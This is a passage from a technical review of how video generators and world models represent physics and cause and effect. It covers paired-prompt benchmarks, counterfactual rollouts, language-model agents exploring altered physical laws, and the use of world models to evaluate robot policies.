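where M is the star's mass and r the planet's position relative to the star. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the star. When Liu and colleagues cut the window to two positions, the probes' R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

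This shows that a network's design can determine which method it learns, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. A network that sees only two positions almost has to calculate the last term, and Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they already knew Newton's law. They also gave every star the same mass, so the force per unit of mass depended on position alone. Most importantly, they showed that probes could read the force inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network would use that kind of information in a new task. Liu and colleagues didn't run the inductive bias probe on their models.

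### Why accuracy can't tell the methods apart

For a lone planet circling a star, the ellipse and the force describe the same path. On familiar orbits, the ellipse-fitting network was more accurate because it could average out the noise over 100 positions, while the force-based network had only two. A tester who compared the networks on those orbits would have preferred the wrong one.

The methods should give different predictions after an event that the training data never included. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new orbit, the force-based method could predict the new path from two positions after the collision. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one until all 100 positions came from after the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that models based on mechanisms would do better in unfamiliar conditions, but they didn't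 test this.

Probes can suggest which method a model uses, but its behavior outside the training range is more direct evidence. The orbit results don't conflict with the theorems by Richens and colleagues, because those theorems apply only to agents that succeed across a wide range of goals or interventions, and the orbit model had succeeded at only one task.

One success outside the range isn't conclusive either, because unfamiliar cases can be easy. In Xue and colleagues' cube test, the error was lower outside the range than inside it, perhaps because some of the new scenes contained only one cube.

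### From small models to large ones

Kang and colleagues' largest model had 456 million parameters and was trained only on videos of simple shapes. A commercial generator is much larger and has trained on footage of far more kinds of events, so many cases that would be new to a small model fall between examples in its training data. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this helps. Probes by Esmati and colleagues, tested partly on videos from Kang and colleagues' simulator, showed that large generators also hold relevant information internally.

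Large models fine-tuned on simulated clips can have the same weakness. In *PISA Experiments* (2025), a video generator learned to make objects fall from a small number of simulated clips, but there were limits to how well the training generalized. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) tested a version of the video generator OpenSora that had been fine-tuned on simulated motion. Its acceleration error nearly doubled when drops were higher, throws faster and ramps steeper than in its training videos. Rewarding the model for obeying Newton's laws reduced the errors inside and outside the training range.

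Large models may fail differently, however. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gave three older open generators a starting picture and a prompt specifying a physical setting, such as gravity on the Moon or Jupiter, and calculated the gravity in the resulting video. A model that copies the nearest familiar case should follow ordinary requests but stop at the edge of the familiar range for extreme ones. If a model has a single default, such as Earth's gravity, its results should move toward that value.

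Neither explanation fitted the results. In CogVideoX, the result depended mostly on the seed, the number that sets the random noise generation starts from. One seed gave a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² whether the request was for 5 or 15, and another gave about 7.1. Averaging over many seeds would hide this. The evidence is patchy, because 10 of the 18 combinations of model and physical quantity produced no motion that the software could measure. The test also differs from Kang and colleagues' because it described the physics in words, while their models were given opening frames that showed the ball's speed. A model might fail to follow a request for weak gravity and still continue a slow fall correctly.

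Experiments on small models show what can go wrong and how to detect it, but not how often a large model will make errors. To estimate that more closely, a developer could withhold one kind of event from a large model's training videos and then test the model on it. Outsiders can't run that experiment because they don't control the training data.

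## Tests that change one cause at a time

Outsiders can still choose a large model's inputs, so they can test causal structure by asking for the same street twice, once with a car that brakes and once with a car that doesn't, and comparing the two videos. The videos should differ where the braking has an effect and match everywhere else.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

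Suppose someone collects 1,000 dashcam clips to find out whether hard braking prevents crashes. The numbers here are invented.

| Road ahead | Clips | Driver brakes hard | Crashes after braking | Crashes without braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 100 | 90 | 18 | 10 |
| Clear | 900 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Drivers who braked hard crashed in 18 of 100 clips. Drivers who didn't brake crashed in 10 of 900, or about 1 percent. Hard braking and crashes occur together in these clips because drivers mostly brake hard when something is in the way. The 18 percent is the probability of a crash given that we observe a driver braking, usually written P(crash | brake).

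An intervention is different. It asks how likely a crash would be if someone made every car brake, whatever was ahead. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x), which means setting the variable X to the value x from outside. If the obstacle is the only thing that affects both braking and crashing, then

P(crash | do(brake)) = P(obstacle) × P(crash | brake, obstacle) + P(clear) × P(crash | brake, clear)

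This comes to 0.1 × 18/90 + 0.9 × 0, or 2 percent. The same calculation for not braking gives 10 percent. Braking therefore cuts the risk to a fifth, although braking looks dangerous in the raw clips. The theorems by Richens and Everitt concern agents that do well under interventions of this kind.

A counterfactual is about one event that has already happened. For example, a driver travelling at 20 metres per second didn't brake and hit a van 30 metres ahead. Whether braking would have prevented the crash depends on the road that day, so an average crash risk of 2 percent can't settle it. A car travelling at speed v that slows at a steady rate a stops within a distance of v²/2a. On a dry road, where a might be 8 m/s², that is 25 metres, and the car stops in time. On a wet road, where a might be 5 m/s², it is 40 metres, and the car still hits the van. Pearl's procedure is to infer the hidden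 conditions from what happened, change the action, and work out the result under the same conditions.

Most training videos are observations, but a robot or car that plans ahead must predict the effects of interventions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that skilled operators choose actions that suit the scene, so a model can predict the usual outcome from the scene alone and ignore the action. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested for this by keeping the state fixed and changing the action. Predictions were less sensitive to the action where the expert's goal-directed habits shaped the training data, which suggests that the models partly relied on those habits. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) concludes that developers need data from interventions, not just more clips.

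### Two prompts with one difference

A model can generate one video of a car braking hard and another of a car braking gently, each convincing on its own, in which both cars stop at the same spot. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 319 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a real frame from a driving or robot dataset, taken just before the action begins, and differ in one variable: how slippery a surface is, what an object is made of, what stands in the way, or where, when or how forcefully an action happens. The prompts don't mention the outcome.

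Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, answers yes or no to questions of four kinds:

- Adherence: did the requested action happen?
- Physics: did things move lawfully?
- Environment: did the background and the other objects stay as they were?
- Outcome: did the two videos end differently, in the way the change predicts?

The judge applies the first three to each video alone and then to the pair. For a pair, the physics question also requires the videos to unfold alike until the change takes effect and to diverge afterward. The paired score is the average of the four paired results. Cai and colleagues published paired scores for nine models in May 2026.

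| Model | Average, each video alone | Average, pairs | Physics, each video alone | Physics, pairs | Outcome, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 70.5% | 42.6% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 69.7% | 40.1% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 74.0% | 28.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 65.5% | 23.8% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-2B | 50.8% | 32.9% | 55.2% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
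| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 58.6% | 20.7% | 26.0% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 46.1% | 28.4% | 52.0% | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| HunyuanVideo1.5 | 51.7% | 27.0% | 64.4% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 34.2% | 22.7% | 42.5% | 10.7% | 11.3% |

The four open models (Cosmos, Wan, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX) averaged about 28 percent. The nine models don't include Gemini Omni, Seedance 2.5 or Cosmos 3, so the table doesn't show what the newest generators can do.

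In one failed test, a car braked hard on a dry road and then on ice. Friction slows a car at μg, so it stops within v²/(2μg). At 15 metres per second, that is about 16 metres on dry asphalt, with μ at 0.7, and 115 metres on ice, with μ at 0.1. The model drew the snow correctly, but the car stopped in nearly the same distance. In another test, a robot's gripper picked up a marker even though it had closed in mid-air. Some models got the direction of the effect wrong. In one video, the camera car should have braked and fallen back from a taxi, but the gap shrank.

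### How much the paired score shows

The paired score makes weak models look more responsive than they are. Two identical videos have identical backgrounds, so a model that ignores the change can still score 25 percent. HunyuanVideo did so in one set of overtaking scenes, where every video passed the physics check by itself but every pair passed only the background check. Across the benchmark, the background check supplied 16 of HunyuanVideo's 27 points. The outcome column measures more directly whether a model responds to the cause.

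Paired scores are lower than single scores partly because both videos in a pair must pass, and partly because a model may not respond to the changed cause. If 70.5 percent of Grok Imagine's videos pass the physics check and the passes are independent, both videos pass in about 50 percent of pairs. Its paired physics score was not far below that, at 42.6 percent. The same calculation gives 41 percent for HunyuanVideo, but its paired score was only 12.2 percent. Insensitivity to the change therefore probably explains much more of the gap for HunyuanVideo than for Grok Imagine.

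Failures that only a comparison can reveal were also rarer than the gap suggests. In 314 of the 2,871 pairs, both videos passed every check individually, and 8.3 percent of those pairs, or about 26, still had the wrong outcome. About 2,160 pairs across the benchmark had the wrong outcome, so nearly all of them included a video that had already failed a check. Often the car or robot had not done what the prompt asked. A judge can see that from one video by checking it against the prompt, but not by rating only the physics. The other 26 or so are the worst kind of failure for a planner, because neither video shows a problem when viewed alone.

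Outcome scores averaged 40.4 percent for changes in force, 30.9 for position, 23.9 for materials, 15.5 for obstacles, 15.3 for timing, 14.2 for friction and 7.4 for object mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond more to what is visible in the first frame than to hidden properties such as mass. That fits the low score for mass but not the overall order, because models scored higher on the force of a coming push, which the first frame doesn't show, than on obstacles such as traffic cones, which it does. A simpler explanation is that models do best when the change produces a large, familiar movement. Grok Imagine got every outcome right when the prompts varied how hard a car accelerated, but none right in a set of scenes where a car had to brake behind another.

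The researchers also stated the outcome in Grok Imagine's prompts, for example that the gap to the car ahead would grow. Its outcome score rose only from 45.1 to 52.0 percent, so the model often failed to show the right result even when the prompt stated it.

All these figures depend on Gemini's accuracy as a judge. In 421 samples, it agreed with human labels on 82.3 percent of decisions, nearly matching the 84.0 percent agreement between people. But Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that the same model performed close to chance on most of their tests of paired motion, so it may miss a difference in stopping distance that a tracking program could measure.

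### Keeping the random noise the same

Two videos from one generator can differ even when the prompts are identical, because each starts from different random noise. If the car stops sooner in the video whose prompt includes "hard", the cause may be that word or the noise. Cai and colleagues made one video per prompt, so they couldn't separate the two causes in a given pair. Averaging over many rollouts of each prompt estimates the effect of the intervention, but it doesn't answer the counterfactual question of how a particular rollout would have differed under the other prompt.

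Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, propose a way to answer it for models that generate a scene step by step. They write each step as

xₖ₊₁ = G(x₀, …, xₖ, aₖ, εₖ)

where the x's are the frames so far, aₖ is the action and εₖ is the noise used at that step. The tester saves the noise from the first rollout. To ask what would have happened if the car had braked at step 50, the tester goes back to that step, keeps the same past and the same future noise, and changes only the actions. In Pearl's procedure, the hard part is inferring the hidden conditions. Here the tester already has them on file.

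With the noise fixed, the two rollouts should be identical wherever the change could have no effect. If braking changes the color of a shop awning, the model has made an error that chance can't explain. Ma and colleagues measure this by running a simulator both ways, marking every region where its two runs differ, and adding up the differences between the model's rollouts everywhere else. The measure fails for a dashboard camera, because braking changes the whole view and leaves no unaffected region to compare. A camera fixed at the roadside would avoid that. So far Ma and colleagues have demonstrated the idea only in a small grid world. It also requires access to the noise, which commercial services don't usually give.

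### Several futures from one world

Comparing two videos can also expose a contradiction that involves no mistake in either. Suppose a world model predicts two pushes of the same cube across the same table. In the first rollout, the cube leaves the hand at 1 metre per second and slides 10 centimetres. In the second, it leaves at 2 metres per second and slides 1 metre. Friction alone stops it, so the distance d gives

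μ = v²/(2gd)

The first rollout implies μ ≈ 0.51, which is reasonable for wood on wood. The second implies μ ≈ 0.20, which is reasonable for something smoother. A tester who saw only one rollout would accept it, but the same cube and table can't have both values. The tester can see the contradiction without calculating μ, because doubling the speed should make the cube slide four times as far, whatever the friction, and here it slid ten times as far.

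The tester can measure how serious the contradiction is by comparing two fits. A separate value of μ for each rollout fits both perfectly. If both rollouts must share one value, the smallest average error in distance comes from μ ≈ 0.20, which fits the second push but predicts 25 centimetres for the first, an error of 15 centimetres. Assuming that both pushes happened in one world therefore raises the average error from zero to 7.5 centimetres.

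He, Ding and Yang (2026), in *OneWorld*, published a test of this kind in September. It covers a pushed cube, a pushed rope and poured water, all simulated:

1. The world model receives one starting scene and predicts the results of three different actions.
2. A separate network, trained on the simulator's own images, reads the object's position and shape from the generated videos.
3. The simulator replays each action with every candidate setting of two hidden properties. For the cube these are drag and elasticity, with nine combinations.
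4. The tester finds the best setting for each video separately, then the best single setting for all three.
5. The difference between the two average errors is the "shared-world gap".

The baseline in the table is the action-conditioned model from Xue and colleagues' study. OneWorld is a version that He and colleagues trained to keep its futures consistent.

| Task | Baseline, separate settings | Baseline, one setting | Baseline gap | OneWorld gap | True setting found, baseline | True setting found, OneWorld |
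|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push cube | 0.075 | 0.098 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 59% | 88% |
| Push rope | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 63% | 88% |
| Pour water | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.035 | 0.006 | 50% | 80% |

The last two columns matter because three futures can be consistent with each other and still have the wrong physics. He and colleagues knew the true settings, so they could check whether the best shared setting matched them, and it usually did.

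The gap accounts for only part of the error. Even when each video could have its own setting, the baseline's cube was off by 0.075 on the researchers' scale, more than three times the gap. No available setting could remove this remaining error, which includes mistakes by the network that reads the videos. OneWorld made the futures much more consistent with one another, but it reduced the remaining error only to 0.074, so each future followed physical laws hardly better than before. The gap can't be negative, because three separately chosen settings always fit at least as well as one shared setting. Measurement error can therefore produce a gap even for real events. Running the test on the simulator's own videos would show how large that gap is.

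OneWorld's training relies on a second network that looks at an action and its result and estimates the hidden properties as a probability distribution. If π is the estimate from the starting scene and q₁ to q_K are the estimates after seeing each of K futures, the consistency score is

C = ∫ π(W)^(1−K) q₁(W) … q_K(W) dW

where W stands for the hidden properties. Take a simple case in which friction is either high or low, with even odds at the start. If two futures both point to high friction with 90 percent confidence, C is 2 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or 1.64. If one points to high and the other to low, C is 0.36. If one push barely moves the cube and leaves the odds even, C is exactly 1, so an uninformative push is not penalized. The researchers trained the model to raise C and also used the score to steer each rollout as the model generated it.

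Using the same noise for each future evidently doesn't make a model keep the friction the same. When the three cube rollouts started from the same noise, the gap grew to 0.030. A version of the coupling from Ma and colleagues reduced it only to 0.016.

Replaying actions under known settings is possible only in a simulator. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) proposes a measure of how accurately a model's predictions change with small changes in the action. This measure also requires a simulator, because the tester must return to exactly the same starting state each time, which isn't possible in a real kitchen.

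### Following the command and missing the consequence

In an interactive world, the user changes the cause directly by pressing a key. Pressing "forward" should move the character forward, which is easy to check, and also knock over whatever is in the way. In October, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both effects in *WMEval*. They built nine scenes in the game engine Unity and ran the same sequence of actions in Unity and in the world model. They evaluated six systems, including Google's Project Genie and the open model LingBot-World, though most tests covered only those with suitable controls.

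Software checked the immediate response by measuring how each part of the picture moved from frame to frame and comparing the direction of that motion with the command. A score of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. In two of the scenes, Project Genie and LingBot-World scored between 0.98 and 1.00, but the motion in their videos differed from Unity's by 34 to 77 percent of the size of Unity's motion. In a third scene, Project Genie failed the direction check with a score of −0.33.

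Some of the difference from any single reference video may reflect another physically possible outcome, because a picture of a ball doesn't show its mass or how far one key press should move it.

The domino scene is less open to this objection. A ball rolls into a beam, and the impact should topple a row of dominoes one after another. A vision-language model judged that 3 of Project Genie's 15 videos showed the whole chain, compared with 13 of Unity's 15. The judge wrongly rejected two physically correct chains from Unity, but that is far too few to explain the difference. Project Genie's three successes all came from one of the three ways of aiming the ball. When the judge answered causal questions about single stages, such as why the ball began to move, it got 90 percent right on Project Genie's videos and 100 percent on Unity's. The separate events in Project Genie's videos were mostly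 recognizable, but one event usually didn't lead to the next all the way through the chain.

In a racing scene, Project Genie turned the car as commanded, but the car finished about 9 metres from where Unity's did. Matrix-Game 2.0 moved the camera forward but not the car. Because the picture changed in response to the key, Matrix-Game 2.0 would have passed a test that checked only whether the model reacted. In billiards, the error in momentum and energy was 27 percent for Project Genie and 23 percent for Matrix-Game 2.0, compared with about 5 percent when the software measured Unity's video.

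*WorldExam* found a similar pattern across 20 models. Models that users control through actions moved the main character precisely, but the ground, objects and other characters nearby often didn't respond. Models that take instructions in words were better at interactions but worse at following combined movements.

### Language models in worlds with altered physics

Paired tests also work on text. Fluri and colleagues' bail test, for example, changed only the defendant's criminal record. A language-model agent can run experiments itself, so a tester can check whether the agent changes one cause at a time.

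In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 language models in simulated rooms containing balls, boxes and colored tiles. One room followed ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 had one altered law. In one, heavier objects fell more slowly. In another, two balls swapped colors when they touched, and in a third, a green ball copied the red ball's launch 12 seconds later. The models received no hint of the altered laws. The prompt told them to explore freely and report what they learned. They had up to 100 turns to push, throw or hold objects, wait, or build equipment such as a pendulum.

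To count as a discovery, a report had to pass two checks by another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It had to state the altered law correctly, including which objects the law affected and what triggered it, so a careful account of ordinary events would fail. The recorded experiments also had to support every claim in the report at its stated level of certainty, which ruled out lucky guesses.

| Model | Law correct | Claims supported | Both | Average turns used | Rejected reports on the ordinary room |
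|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 86 | 0 of 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 42 | 2 of 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 92 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 84 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 37 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 11 | 0 of 3 |

The percentages are based on 42 runs per model in the altered rooms. GPT-6 Astra therefore made seven discoveries, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 named the correct law in seven runs, one fewer than GPT-6 Astra, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence.

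Claude Opus 5 could get that zero even if it had evidence for its laws, because a single overconfident claim fails the whole report. A model that explores for 86 turns has more to report, and so more to get wrong, than one that stops after 39. The report could also only use interpretations that the model had written down while exploring, so a law it worked out only at the end wouldn't count as supported.

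A bigger worry is that the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from OpenAI, as do the two models with the highest support scores. GPT-6 Astra approved or rejected the models' equipment proposals, including its own. No person checked any of the verdicts. The judge may have been right every time, but readers would need a second judge from another company, or a sample graded by people, before drawing strong conclusions from the difference between 97.6 percent and zero.

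The records of the runs are better evidence of how the models reasoned. In the room where balls swapped colors, GPT-6 Astra saw a red ball and a blue ball change colors when they collided and change back when they collided again. Either the balls were exchanging colors or each was flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra then made two red balls collide. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping, since that would have turned both blue.

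In the ordinary room, by contrast, DeepSeek-Flash changed two causes at once: the surface and the ball's starting speed. It gave the ball equal pushes on and off a gray tile. The ball traveled farther on the tile, and DeepSeek-Flash concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, at a different speed each time. Yang and colleagues report that the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on the ordinary room for false or unsupported claims.

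A model can also notice a clue without following it up. In one room, a constant force drove the red ball north, and any push on any object switched the force off for 10 seconds. GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball when it noticed the red one start to move. It dropped its planned test, measured the delay and checked whether pushing the blue ball would reset it. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its original plan.

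GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 7 of 42 runs, and in 12 of 42 when it was told that the laws might be altered and given a clue about each room. When it couldn't build equipment, it made only 2 discoveries. These differences are suggestive, but they are small and chance could account for much of them. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no difference because GPT-6 Astra stopped after about 40 turns either way, sometimes before answering questions it had raised itself.

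## World models compared with real robot runs

Testers can also give a world model the actions that a real robot took, then compare the generated video with the robot's recording. These comparisons matter because developers have begun using world models to decide which control software to run on real robots.

### Why developers test policies in generated worlds

A policy is a program that turns a robot's camera images and instructions into movements. Developers save many versions of a policy during training and need to know which one works best. Testing them on real robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. Real trials are also hard to repeat exactly, because objects like a crumpled towel can't be reset to the same shape. Conventional simulators can repeat a trial exactly, but someone has to build each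 scene, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate.

A developer can test a robot policy in a world model, starting from a picture. The policy receives the picture and outputs an action, the world model generates what the camera would show next, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Developers can also test scenes that would be dangerous to stage. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) told a policy to quickly grab a red block in a scene that included a person's hand. In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand. When the researchers rebuilt the scene with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

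If a world model shows failed grasps as successes, the developer may deploy a robot that drops things. The developer may also discard the best version because the model shows its successes as failures. A robot that plans its own movements with a world model acts directly on the model's errors.

### The same actions, predicted and real

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared world models with 335 recordings of two kinds of robot and of human hands. The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. All of the recorded events were real, unlike most of CrashTwin's reference crashes.

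In one recording, the gripper tries to grasp a piece of fruit and misses. A world model given the same actions generated a video in which the gripper picks the fruit up. This video could easily pass a plausibility rating because lifting fruit is physically ordinary, but comparing it with the recording shows that it's wrong.

Most of the recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts, of which roughly 40 percent fail. For each attempt, a vision-language model checks the last generated frame against a description of the real result. Software also measures how close the arm and the handled object stay to their real positions. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The table covers the recordings in which people operated the AgiBot G2 robot.

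| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, whole recording | Position, first 30 s | Position, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

If each attempt counted once as a success or a failure, a model that showed every attempt succeeding would get about 60 percent of the outcomes right. The actual scoring is more detailed, so the comparison is rough, but four of the five models scored below 60 even in the first 30 seconds.

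Cosmos 3's position score of 67.4 is the average of 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. Every model in the study placed the arm more accurately than the object. The arm is easier to place because the model receives the arm's movements as input and only has to draw them. The object's movement depends on whether the fingers close around it, which the model has to predict.

All the scores in the table fell over the whole recording. The models received only the first real frame, so errors could accumulate from one attempt to the next. GE-Sim's scores fell least. It receives the arm's planned pose drawn onto the image, which may help, but its developers had also pretrained it on data from an earlier AgiBot robot. On another make of robot, its overall lead in the first 30 seconds shrank from about 20 points to 7.

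The outcome scores may be too high. Duan and colleagues tested their judge by replacing 40 final frames with frames from before the relevant change. A perfect judge would have rejected nearly all of them, but the scores fell by only 68 percent on average, so the judge probably accepted about a third of the wrong states.

In *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026) used world models to generate videos of a robot doing a task, used a separate network to work out the movements shown, and had a real robot carry them out. The robot almost never succeeded with most models' videos, but it succeeded 40.74 percent of the time with the best model's. Some of the failures may have come from the separate network rather than the videos.

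### Matching success rates, different failures

Suppose a policy fails in 40 of 100 real runs, missing the cup 30 times and dropping it 10 times. If a world model predicts 10 misses and 30 drops, its predicted success rate of 60 percent is right. But a developer who relies on the model will work on the robot's grip when the main problem is its aim.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), also from October, looked for such mismatches in seven world models, using two simulators and a real humanoid robot as references. The results below come from one of the simulators, RoboTwin, where five policies attempted 20 tasks 50 times each. *WorldOracle* replayed fixed actions, but these policies reacted to the generated images, so a wrong image could also change what a policy did next.

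The first test separated planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The models' estimates of how often each kind occurred were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. A second run of the simulator differed from the first by 6.1 points.

The second test examined at which stage of a task each policy failed. For each task, the researchers calculated how well the world model's figures for the five policies correlated with the simulator's. DW05, the best model on success rates, had a correlation of 0.597 for success but only 0.052 for the stage of failure. The simulator's second run had correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, so chance differences between runs can't explain the gap. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66 percent of simulator runs and while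 placing it in 16 percent. In DreamDojo, those figures were 6 and 46 percent.

The third test used 60 pairs of scenes that were nearly identical but had sharply different policy success rates. For one policy, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut success in the simulator from 100 percent to zero. Four world models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points. Across all pairs and models, 95.2 percent of predictions understated the change.

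Zhang and colleagues conclude that world models make policies look less sensitive to their surroundings than they are. Their test supports a narrower claim, because they ran the models only on the two scenes in each pair. A model that put the sharp drop at a slightly different angle would also appear to understate the change. Either error would mislead a developer about when the policy is safe to use, but the two need different fixes.

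### Training data full of successes

*MiraBench* (2026) tested 12 world model configurations on actions designed to fail and found a widespread tendency to predict success. One likely cause is that robot training data consist mostly of demonstrations by skilled operators, who usually succeed. Larger models didn't reliably follow actions better.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, formalize the earlier point that a model trained on skilled operators' choices can ignore the action. If the data contain only one action, π(x), for each starting situation x, any predictor f(x, a) has a counterpart,

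h(x) = f(x, π(x))

that fits the data equally well without using the action. Xu and colleagues don't claim to have found this mechanism inside a trained model.

In October they published a fix that adds the missing comparisons to the training data, much as the paired prompts in *What-If World* do for testing. They take a successful demonstration, keep its beginning, and then change the actions, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. Small changes often don't make the task fail, so they run each altered version in a simulator or on a real robot to check. The world model then trains on both the failures and the altered versions that still succeed, along with its usual data.

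The table compares this with the same amount of extra training on the usual data alone. The model outputs a value for each series of actions, and a value above 0.5 counts as predicted success. The last column gives AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. Only the first group of simulated tasks supplied altered demonstrations for training.

| Task group | Failures predicted as successes | Successes predicted as failures | AUC |
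|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.5% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| Object | 53.8% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.48 → 0.49 |

The last row shows that a model can have a low rate of false successes and still predict poorly. On LIBERO-10, the model predicted failure for almost every run, so it rarely labeled a failed run a success, but it also couldn't identify the successful ones. On the Goal tasks, three repeat trainings did worse than the one in the table, and the rate of false successes averaged 38 percent across all four trainings.

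Xu and colleagues also tested the repair on a real robot arm that moved a cup. Software checked whether each predicted ending looked more like a recorded success or a recorded failure. For 30 runs that failed, the predicted ending looked like a success in 27 cases after extra training on successful demonstrations and in 10 after the repair. Three people also judged videos for 15 of these runs without knowing which model had made each video. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of the videos from before the repair and in none from after it.

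Altered demonstrations also seemed to work better than ordinary failures. With 140 failures of each kind, the gap between the average values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 for altered demonstrations and 0.014 for failures that a policy produced by itself. But the test favored altered demonstrations, because its failures were also demonstrations altered with the same kinds of change. Better predictions didn't raise average task success in the simulator, which was 96.8 percent with ordinary extra training and 96.6 percent with the repair.

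Other work supports training on failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) used counterfactual training to reduce the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a model that had learned how attempts fail predicted success rates that were within 2.4 points of the real ones on average.

### Foreseeing where a model will be wrong

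Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue more broadly that world models go wrong where their training data are thin. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks and looked for warning signs that don't require knowing the real outcome:

- Converting a predicted embedding into an image and back again changes it a lot.
- The model's estimate of the next state keeps shifting as it removes noise.
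- Predictions from different random noise disagree with one another.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three measures, so Hansen and Wang divided each by the amount of motion. On about 9,000 new sequences, higher values of each measure went with lower quality in the model's longer predictions, with a correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude.

They then used the first sign to choose what data to collect. On ten new tasks, 50 runs per task raised the model's planning score from 0.276 to 0.325, where 1 is best. Runs by experts or by people playing freely raised it to 0.362. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so the differences are uncertain. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on real robots.

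Like any test of self-agreement, comparing predictions generated from different noise misses a mistake that the model makes every time. The test sequences also weren't ones a planner had selected for their high predicted scores.

### When a planner searches for the best prediction

A planner tries many actions in a world model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Suppose a careful grasp really works 70 percent of the time and a fast grasp 50 percent. The world model's estimate for each is equally likely to be 30 points too high or 30 points too low, independently of the other, so its errors average zero for both actions.

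| Estimate, careful | Estimate, fast | Planner chooses | Predicted success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Careful | 100% | 70% |
| 100% | 20% | Careful | 100% | 70% |
| 40% | 80% | Fast | 80% | 50% |
| 40% | 20% | Careful | 40% | 70% |
| | | Average | 80% | 65% |

The planner predicts 80 percent success but achieves 65 percent, because it is more likely to choose an action when the model overrates it. Searching over more actions widens this gap. Among ten different fast grasps, at least one almost always gets an estimate of 80 percent. The average prediction then rises to about 90 percent, while real success falls to about 60 percent.

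Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, show that if N candidate actions are about equally good and their errors follow independent bell curves of width σ, the chosen action looks better than it is by about

σ√(2 ln N)

The formula gives 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000. It is only a guide, because real planners adjust their candidates as they search.

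In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested a planner that samples 300 series of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predictions, samples new ones near those, and repeats. In a simulated task that requires passing through a door in a wall, its plan worked in 56 percent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted result kept improving. Warning scores based on the model's predictions were little better than guessing at separating plans that had gone wrong from those that still worked.

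Tian and colleagues added a consistency test that raised success after 30 rounds from 39 to 76 percent. They trained a small network to infer the robot's actions from two successive states, applied it to the states that the world model predicted, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. The test catches a plan that relies on an impossible jump through the wall, because the planned movements don't add up to the predicted change of position.

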